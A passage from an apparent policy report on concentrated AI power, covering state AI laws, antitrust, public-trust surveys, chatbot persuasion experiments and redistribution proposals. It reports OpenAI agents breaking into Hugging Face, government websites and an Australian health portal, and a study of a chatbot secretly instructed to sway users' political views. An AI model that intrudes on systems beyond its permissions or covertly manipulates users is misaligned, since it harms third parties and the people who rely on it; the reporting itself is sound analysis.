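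The signatories also have political ties to President Trump, who would have to object to a breach. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation is a reason to want an enforcer who doesn't depend on the US president, though this doesn't prove that it bought anything.

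### State laws and small fines

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The main duties in both states apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover start-ups. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

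The fines are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. At its October revenue rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that amount in six and a half minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or about $2.4 billion for Anthropic.

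A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose skipping a safety report saves a company 1% of one day's revenue. For Anthropic that would be about $2.2 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the fine would have to be about $9 million to deter it.

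A company that breaks the law risks more than a fine. If it hides an incident, it may lose customers and give lawyers evidence for a much larger claim. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action under California's anti-hacking law. Duball reports that the complaint also cites SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't avoid liability on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. If courts agree, developers could owe damages in proportion to the harm, with no $1 million limit. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

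### Finding out what happened

A duty to report incidents helps only if the company notices them and the law covers them. OpenAI didn't notice when its agents entered the websites of two federal agencies. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions. Another agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox, and that it then left the case off a published list of incidents.

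That delay of at least ten days would have exceeded New York's 72-hour limit if the law had been in force and had applied. The law might not have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into a website without physically hurting anyone.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would define how companies report incidents. The three companies know more about such incidents than any regulator does, which is a good reason to consult them but not to let them decide what the public hears.

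Outside experts also depend on what a company chooses to show them. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic allowed METR to see examples withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

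### Three proposals in Congress

A federal regulator with legal powers could act without AI companies' permission. Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would create one inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law, but each would set up tests, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

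| Proposal | Main difference | Status, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version published |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

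Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump, who has so far opposed federal AI legislation, could still veto a bill. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period.

All three proposals would give more power to the department that sent the June letter. That power would be easier to challenge under a law with published criteria and a right of appeal than when the department uses it through a private letter. But appeals would have to be quick, because one that takes a year would do little for a company whose model will be out of date in six months.

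### Five years to an antitrust remedy

The case against Google's search business shows how slowly courts can deal with a powerful company. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, arguing that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The trial began in September 2023. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. The remedies required Google to share some search data with competitors and stop making exclusive deals, but let it keep its Chrome browser. Both sides then appealed.

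When the case against Google began, Anthropic did not exist, and ChatGPT was two years away. The judge wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app. The remedy may help competitors in AI, but it came five years after the case began, which is enough time for many generations of frontier models. A company that won customers through illegal deals in 2026 might not face a remedy until 2031, when its competitors could be gone.

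Some of the delay comes from steps that protect defendants. Google could question witnesses and dispute the government's economics, and a court that skipped those steps would make more mistakes. Judges can act faster by granting a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct before trial, but the government first has to show that it will probably win.

### Whether AI could make courts and regulators stronger

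AI could also help the people who enforce the law. An agency with good AI could read millions of a company's documents, compare the company's public claims with its internal records and test its models without hiring thousands of specialists. Rozenshtein, despite his warnings, expects AI to improve government. He also proposes giving courts access to independent AI experts and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995.

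FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator, uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day, far more than human analysts could check. It can do this because brokers have to report their trades. AI developers have no comparable duty to hand over records of what their models do, and a regulator without those records can't monitor them in the same way.

AI would speed up some parts of a lawsuit more than others. If it had halved the three years before the Google trial, the remedy would still have come about three and a half years after the case was filed. Companies could also use AI to produce more arguments and documents for the other side to read. If both sides had equally good AI, the richer side could afford to run more of it.

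Regulators would also have to choose whose AI to use. An agency investigating Anthropic could use OpenAI's model, but both companies have an interest in light regulation. An open-weight model running on the government's own computers would avoid this problem, though it would be some months behind the models under investigation. A judge who relied on AI to explain a technical dispute would likewise need to know who had trained it.

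## What concentrated AI does to public trust

Anyone who relies on AI has to trust three different things: that the AI works, that the company behind it will behave well, and that the government will step in if the company doesn't. Someone may think ChatGPT gives good answers and still distrust OpenAI.

Trust is a belief about how a system, company or government will behave, while trustworthiness is whether it will actually behave that way. People are better off distrusting an untrustworthy company, so a fall in trust isn't always a loss.

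### How each kind of trust could fall

People trust that AI works partly because they can check it. If a developer secretly changes a model's instructions or substitutes a cheaper version, users may notice worse answers but can't find out why. They can compare the answers with those from another company's model, if there is one. This comparison matters most where even experts need AI to understand what AI has discovered. Narrow gains in AI probably do less damage to this kind of trust, but a patient could reasonably doubt a medical chatbot whose owner profits from the treatments it recommends.

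Customers can trust a company they know little about if it would lose a lot by betraying them. Suppose a company makes $1 billion a year in profit and could make another $30 million by secretly selling users' conversations. If exposure would cost it a tenth of its profit, or $100 million, it would end up $70 million worse off if caught. If customers have no other supplier and exposure would cost it only 1%, or $10 million, it would end up $20 million better off even if caught. Secrecy also makes exposure less likely. People who gain little from AI have less reason to give its owners the benefit of the doubt. Legally enforceable duties could make a company safer to deal with even when customers can't leave.

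Trust in government depends on whether officials seem to control AI companies or protect them. The US government finished a testing framework in August 2026 but kept it secret, so Americans can't use it to judge which officials are doing. If AI's profits go to a few companies whose executives donate to politicians, voters may suspect that the politicians favor those companies in return, even when they don't. A government that buys all its AI from one company can't credibly threaten to shut that company down.

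### Trust that AI hasn't earned

Too much trust can be as harmful as too little. Suppose one AI answer in 20 is wrong, a wrong answer costs the user $400, and a check that would catch the error costs $5. An unchecked answer costs the user $20 on average, so checking is worthwhile. But a user who thinks only one answer in 200 is wrong expects to lose $2 per answer, so they don't check.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The New Times reports that 66% relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes at work because of AI. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, so stated trust is evidently a poor guide to how carefully people use them.

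Concentration makes this carelessness more harmful. If most people use the same model, they all receive the same errors and have no competing answers to check them against. A public that trusts a company too much is also less likely to demand audits of it.

### What the surveys found

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks about companies and government separately. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February survey of American adults, and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers 25 countries. The communications firm Edelman (2026) asks about trust in institutions generally, which is useful for comparison.

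| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 in 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% willing |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 American adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had "not too much" or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | The same adults | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had "not too much" or none |
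| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively | Median of 55% had at least some, 32% did not |
| Edelman, 2026 | General population in 28 countries, online | Trust in business, government, media and NGOs "to do what is right" | Average of 66% in developing countries, 49% in developed ones |

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, but the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%.

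Overall distrust of the government rose from 62% to 67% over the same period. It rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, which probably explains more of the change than anything the AI companies did.

Survey results also depend heavily on wording. In Pew's 2025 survey, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in their government to regulate AI, according to Futurism. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". That was the lowest share of any country in that survey, whereas Greece was lowest in Pew's, at 22%. The two results don't show that distrust jumped by 20 points in under a year, because it was already 62% in 2024 when the question was about "confidence".

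None of these surveys can show that concentrated control causes distrust. For that, researchers would have to compare people who face a single supplier, or a secretive one, with similar people who don't. They could do this in an experiment by randomly varying how they describe an AI service, its owner and its competitors to participants.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults taken between 16 June and 19 July, just after the government forced Anthropic's best models offline. In it, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, statistically the same share as in the spring, before the order. The order evidently didn't change many minds on that question.

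The same survey found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people more optimistic or optimists are more willing to use it.

### Richer and poorer countries

Edelman's figures suggest that people in developing countries are more trusting of institutions in general, by 17 percentage points. If they also report more trust in AI, that may have little to do with AI or who controls it.

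A country's income is a poor predictor of whether its people trust it to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to do so, but so did about two-thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia. IT-Online reports that 53% of people in Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya, so some respondents in poorer countries were judging something they knew little about. Edelman's survey also runs online, according to the Edelman Trust Institute's *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Global Report* (2026), so it leaves out many people in poorer countries who have no internet access.

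Most countries depend on AI from the United States or China, but people tend to trust those two countries less than their own to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, compared with 55% who trusted their own country. The median for the European Union, which has none of the leading AI developers, was 53%.

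Dependence on foreign companies produces more distrust in some countries than in others. Edelman found that 75% of Canadians trusted companies based in Canada but only 44% trusted foreign ones. In Brazil the figures were 60% and 53%. The questions covered all large companies, so the answers are only a rough guide to how Brazilians would feel about relying on an American AI developer.

Within countries, low-income workers are more likely to expect AI to leave them behind. Edelman's survey found that 54% of them expected this, compared with 31% of high-income workers, according to ASIS International. In Britain and the United States, the share among low-income workers was above 65%. This is consistent with the idea that trust falls when few people benefit from AI, but poorer workers may be more pessimistic about any economic change.

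### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned data centres outright, and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states but agrees on the result.

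Votes are better evidence than poll answers because they have consequences, including lost jobs and tax revenue. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected the data centres, and that citizens had initiated more than half of the measures. Many of these communities were therefore already worried, and not typical of the country. But Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found opposition nationally, reporting that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% who would oppose a nuclear power plant.

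Most opponents of data centres give practical reasons. When Gallup asked them to explain in their own words, half mentioned the centres' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were concerned about local quality of life, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself. Gallup didn't mention the power of AI companies in its summary.

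Complaints about unfairly shared gains were much more common in a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. If Milltown gave respondents a list of reasons, that could explain much of the difference, because people often agree with an objection they wouldn't have raised themselves.

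Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's survey knew that they lived near a data centre. Miquel Vila, an analyst who tracks the protests, told Bove that "what they oppose is AI", but the Annenberg survey suggests otherwise. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while opinions of AI hardly changed, and heavy users of AI were almost as opposed as people who never used it. Residents of Ypsilanti Township in Michigan are also fighting a data centre planned by a public university and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which no technology company would run, though a nuclear weapons laboratory may attract objections of its own.

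Some opponents object to who decides and who benefits. Mahoney describes a long-standing demand by Black environmental activists for a real say in what gets built near them. Ruddock quotes a Texas organiser who resented officials for closing schools while "giving billions to data centers". These complaints are mostly about the power to choose a site or grant a tax break. The votes are good evidence that people don't want to bear AI's local burdens, but only weak evidence of who they think should control the models.

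Local bans could even help the companies that already dominate AI. If new data centres become harder to build, existing ones become more valuable, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

### How persuasive a chatbot can be

Distrust of AI companies doesn't stop people from using their chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini. A chatbot's owner could try to influence these people through the chatbot's training, sources or system prompt (the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation). In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. A subtler bias might be harder to spot.

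*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can persuade people who agree to a conversation. Three of its four experiments were about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

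| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

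The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion depended more on how many factual claims the AI made than on how many were true. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, so their trust did not track how trustworthy the persuader was.

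In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

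Hackenburg and colleagues say that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But a supplier could still favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. The choice of supplier also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not protect people. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference.

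### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most people don't ask a chatbot to argue with them about politics, so an owner who wanted to change their minds would have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test this. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

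One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

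Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark is apparently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

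A small effect could still matter if one company reached enough people. If ChatGPT's users are 44% of voters and hidden persuasion shifted their votes by 1 point, the result would move by about 0.4 points, enough to decide a very close referendum. This estimate is probably too high for most issues, because Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive and keep trying for years.

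Participants in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased. They trusted it as much as the control group did, but were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage manipulation. The cost would be much lower for a company with no serious competitors, because its users would lack good alternatives.

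Outsiders could also catch a company by repeatedly asking its chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in the answers. They would need accounts with realistic histories, since a chatbot that remembers its users could treat an auditor differently from a voter. Comparing several companies' answers would help reveal a bias in any one of them, but only if the companies are independent of one another.

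## Ways to spread control and benefits, and what they cost

A government that wanted to spread the gains from AI could share out money, access to models, or control over the companies that build them. Having one doesn't guarantee the others. People who receive a monthly AI dividend may have no say in what AI companies do, and a business with full access to a model can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

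| Proposal | Link it would break | What it spreads | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control, separation, neutrality rules | Costly inputs leave few firms | Access | Competition authorities and courts, sometimes legislatures |
| Compulsory sale of internal models | A short lead becomes a large one | Access | Legislatures where the leading developers are based |
| Research commons | Companies control the tools of discovery | Access, some control | Governments, donors, owners of chips |
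| Open-weight release | Users depend on a supplier | Access, control over use | One developer |
| Capital taxes or citizen ownership | Income moves from workers to owners | Money, and control if shares carry votes | Legislatures, preferably in several countries |
| Windfall Clause | Profits stay in a few countries | Money | The companies that sign |
| AI that puts the law before its owner, audits, shared government access | Economic control becomes political control | Control | Developers, governments, legislatures |

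### Keeping several suppliers in the market

Merger control lets an authority block a purchase that would remove a competitor. Some AI companies have hired a rival's staff and licensed its technology instead of buying it, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. Britain's competition authority decided that this deal counted as a merger but cleared it. In a slump, blocking a purchase might not save the competitor, for example if a developer were about to fail and the only bidder was the cloud company it owed money to.

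Separation would force a cloud company to give up either its data centres or its AI models, so it would have no model of its own to favour. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic analysis of how owners of AI services might shut out rivals, treats this as a last resort because one company can often run both businesses more cheaply than two. It instead recommends rules of conduct, under which the company keeps both businesses but must serve rivals on fair terms, and a regulator audits it. *AI Neutrality* (2026) includes draft legislation based on the similar idea that a model is a platform whose owner also sells applications.

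A regulator could test for unfair treatment by sending the same requests through a developer's own application and a rival's, then comparing speed, quality and price. Safety restrictions complicate this, because a developer that withholds its strongest model may be protecting either the public or its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* would allow restrictions that serve a real safety purpose. If Anthropic sold a drug-discovery service built on Mythos but refused Mythos to a rival drug company that had passed the same vetting, safety would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

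Separating AI developers from the companies that adapt their models would lose some benefits of integration. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that adapts AI for customers puts more effort into adapting it after merging with the developer, because it no longer pays a licence fee. But it can no longer switch to a newcomer's model that is easier to adapt. Separation should therefore help most when good new models appear often, as they have since 2023.

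*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that some parts of the industry may also be natural monopolies. Splitting one in two means paying for training twice, so customers gain only if competition saves them more than the extra cost. Otherwise, a regulator would do better to leave the firm whole and control its prices and terms.

Interoperability, which lets customers combine or exchange different companies' products, is less disruptive than breaking those companies up. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a right to move data is of little use without compatible formats and affordable transfers. It also notes that a choice of applications doesn't make a market competitive if they all depend on the same cloud or model. Governments could require documented interfaces, exportable records and a workable way to switch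 providers in their own contracts. This needs no new law and could start long before a court finished an antitrust case.

### Selling the models that companies use themselves

Cotra thinks keeping several companies equally advanced would be hard and would leave each company less time for safety work. She suggests an alternative rule that any model a company uses internally must also be on sale to everyone else. The leading company could still build each model first, but it could no longer use one for months while rivals, auditors and governments had only weaker models. Someone outside the company would have to verify that it complied.

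*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a narrower version, in which developers must offer their internal models to researchers at competing companies. If Anthropic built a better programming model to speed up its research, Google DeepMind could use the same model and spend its own money on something else, such as data from scientific experiments. Anthropic would then gain less of an advantage from automating its research and have less reason to rush. Developers care about this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch.

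A company could evade either rule by selling a weakened version or charging an absurd price. It could also reserve 99% of its chips for its own researchers and sell the rest at a fair price, which would leave rivals hardly able to use its model. A workable rule would therefore have to cover quantity as well as price, which would put a regulator in charge of dividing up scarce chips. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* concedes that the American government lacks the technical capacity to check how companies use their internal models.

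The narrower rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that are behind would get better tools. Developers also earn a lot of money from programming models, so they would keep improving them even without a research advantage. Someone would also have to decide which companies count as competitors, and a list of today's leaders would leave out start-ups, the public and most other countries.

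Cotra's broader version includes them but conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from attackers. A company could sell the full model to vetted buyers and a restricted version to everyone else, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable. If the law also barred a leading company from using a model until both versions were ready, its own researchers would have to wait for the safeguards, which would slow the company down and give it a strong commercial reason to finish them.

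### A research commons, open weights and small copies

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues for a research commons where scientists from many institutions could work at the frontier without joining a private company. As an example of concentrated power, he cites an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

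The commons would need vast amounts of compute, access to the best models and skilled staff. Governments and philanthropists would pay for it, and companies would contribute. Konwinski admits that its budget would not match those of the largest developers, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

The budget gap would be large. OpenAI's research compute probably costs about $25 billion in 2026. In Tadepalli's model, where software progress depends on research compute to the power of 0.45, a commons with $1 billion of compute and as much labour as OpenAI would progress at

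(1/25)^0.45 ≈ 0.23

or a bit less than a quarter of OpenAI's speed. That would be too slow to offer an alternative to the leading models, but it could support a great deal of research on safety, science and how existing models work. The commons could also fail if a committee of established scientists gave most of the compute to their own institutions, or if the companies that donated chips chose the projects.

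Open-weight release spreads control further, since nobody can switch off a model that people already run on their own computers. Only one developer has to be willing to release a model. But *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that adopting an open model doesn't in itself give Europeans the knowledge to change it or replace the technology it depends on. A ministry that can run a Chinese model but can't retrain it would still depend on Chinese developers for new versions.

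Publishing a model's weights creates safety risks because the developer can't recall them and users can remove the safeguards. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will eventually reach open models, so a smaller group could carry out a damaging attack. Wide release makes it harder for a company or president to monopolise AI, but easier for a small group to disrupt a government. Delaying release would reduce the risk from hacking more than the risk from biological weapons.

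Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest, as a compromise, requiring large developers to publish small "analog" models, trained in similar ways to their largest models and partly on those models' outputs. Outsiders could study how the training works and look for faults without getting the most dangerous abilities. However, some faults may appear only in larger models, and a small model wouldn't help a company that needs the best AI to compete.

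### Taxing AI capital or giving people a share of it

As labour's share of income falls, taxes on wages raise less and people need another source of income. Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic income (UBI) with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in companies and so a share of their profits. They ask which policies would still reduce inequality once AI could do every essential task and nearly all income went to the owners of physical capital.

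| Policy | Effect on inequality once AI can do all essential work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lasting, through both ownership and income | Fails if people can sell their stakes |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as UBI | Lasting, through income only | Owners can hide capital or move it abroad |
| Auctioned permits to build chips and robots, paid out as UBI | Lasting, through income only | Needs close monitoring of factories and data centres |
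| Tax on land or energy, paid out as UBI | Weaker | Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as UBI | Weaker | Misses resources that AI uses for anything besides human consumption |
| Tax on AI use (a "token tax"), paid out as UBI | Fades to nothing | AI software earns a shrinking share of income |

Growiec and colleagues recommend universal basic capital or a universal basic income that is funded by a capital tax and grows with capital income. But their model leaves out market power, and a token tax would still raise money if a monopoly developer kept its prices high.

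Their two recommendations have similar effects on income inequality. Suppose again that the richest 1% own 35% of capital and earn 10% of labour income, and that capital receives 90% of all income. The richest 1% then get 32.5% of all income. If the government takes a fifth of all capital and divides it equally, their share falls to 26.4%. If it leaves ownership alone but taxes capital income at 20% and divides the revenue equally, their share also falls to 26.4%.

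It is easier to undo a tax than to take back shares that people already own, at least where courts protect property. A legislature can cut a tax in one budget, and owners would lobby for the cut. Capital flight threatens both policies. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, since a company can move its headquarters more easily than its customers.

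The most ambitious American proposal is a June 2026 bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the proposed sovereign wealth fund would pay every American more than $1,000.

That payment looks optimistic. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion. The shareholders who own the other half of the companies would get the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. The Magnificent Seven made a combined $608 billion in 2025. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would then shrink unless the price of its remaining shares kept rising.

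The fund would also have votes, which seven commissioners could use to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports this as democratic input into decisions that investors now make alone. But one commission would hold half the shares of every leading AI company. The companies might compete less if they had the same main owner, and a president who gained control of the commission would gain influence over all of them. Shares without votes would avoid this danger, but the public would lose its say in the companies' decisions.

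Interest in public stakes extends well beyond the left. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman has called for a public wealth fund and that Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a UBI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. His suspicion about regulation is reasonable, because a government that owns shares in AI companies can lose money by restraining them.

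Smaller schemes could start sooner. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* describes a Progressive Policy Institute project to design "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when an occupation changes broadly. Workers wouldn't have to prove that they lost their own jobs because of AI. The insurance would need to cover people who trained for an occupation but never entered it, since so far AI seems to have affected young people mostly by reducing hiring.

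### What a windfall would pay each person

Under a Windfall Clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes it as a middle way between philanthropy, which is unreliable, and taxes, which may fall short if a few developers make monopoly profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues suggest rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of world output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

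World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, so the first two thresholds would be about $118 billion and $1.18 trillion. A company that made $2 trillion, more than three times the Magnificent Seven's combined profit, would owe

1% × ($1,182bn − $118bn) + 20% × ($2,000bn − $1,182bn) ≈ $174 billion

Divided among the world's 8.3 billion people, that is $21 each per year.

| Company's annual profit | Amount owed | Per person, worldwide | Per person, if shared only among the 800 million living on less than $3 a day |
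|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.46 | $5 |
| $2 trillion | $174 billion | $21 | $218 |
| $5 trillion | $774 billion | $93 | $968 |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | $750 | $7,800 |

A windfall of this size would do far more good as aid to the poorest than as a global basic income. A basic income of $21 a year wouldn't replace anybody's wages, but $218 a year in aid is about 60 cents a day, a substantial raise for someone living on less than $3 a day.

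The amount also depends heavily on how concentrated the profits are. If five companies made $400 billion each, they would owe about $14 billion in total, although their combined profit would be the same $2 trillion. A single company could therefore try to reduce what it owes by dividing itself on paper. The thresholds rise with the world economy, so if world output doubled, the company with $2 trillion in profit would owe only $18 billion, or about $2 per person.

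O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could legally sign such a promise because it costs little at the time. They assume a 1% chance that a company will owe $488 billion a year from 2060, and put the present cost at about $650 million, though their assumptions seem to imply closer to $1 billion. The argument weakens as enormous profits become more likely. A board that now put the chance at 20% would be giving up 20 times as much, and its shareholders might well object.

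Companies would sign more readily if the clause also made competition safer. A promise to give away part of the winnings makes winning less valuable, which reduces the temptation to release AI before it is safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) modelled such a race and found that firms benefited from signing in a wide range of scenarios and signed more often when the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were. The firms were simulated, however, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that real ones would use loopholes or accounting tricks.

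### Sharing benefits between countries

A national dividend pays nothing to people in other countries. If the Sanders fund's $350 billion were split among everyone in the world instead of only Americans, each person would get about $42 a year.

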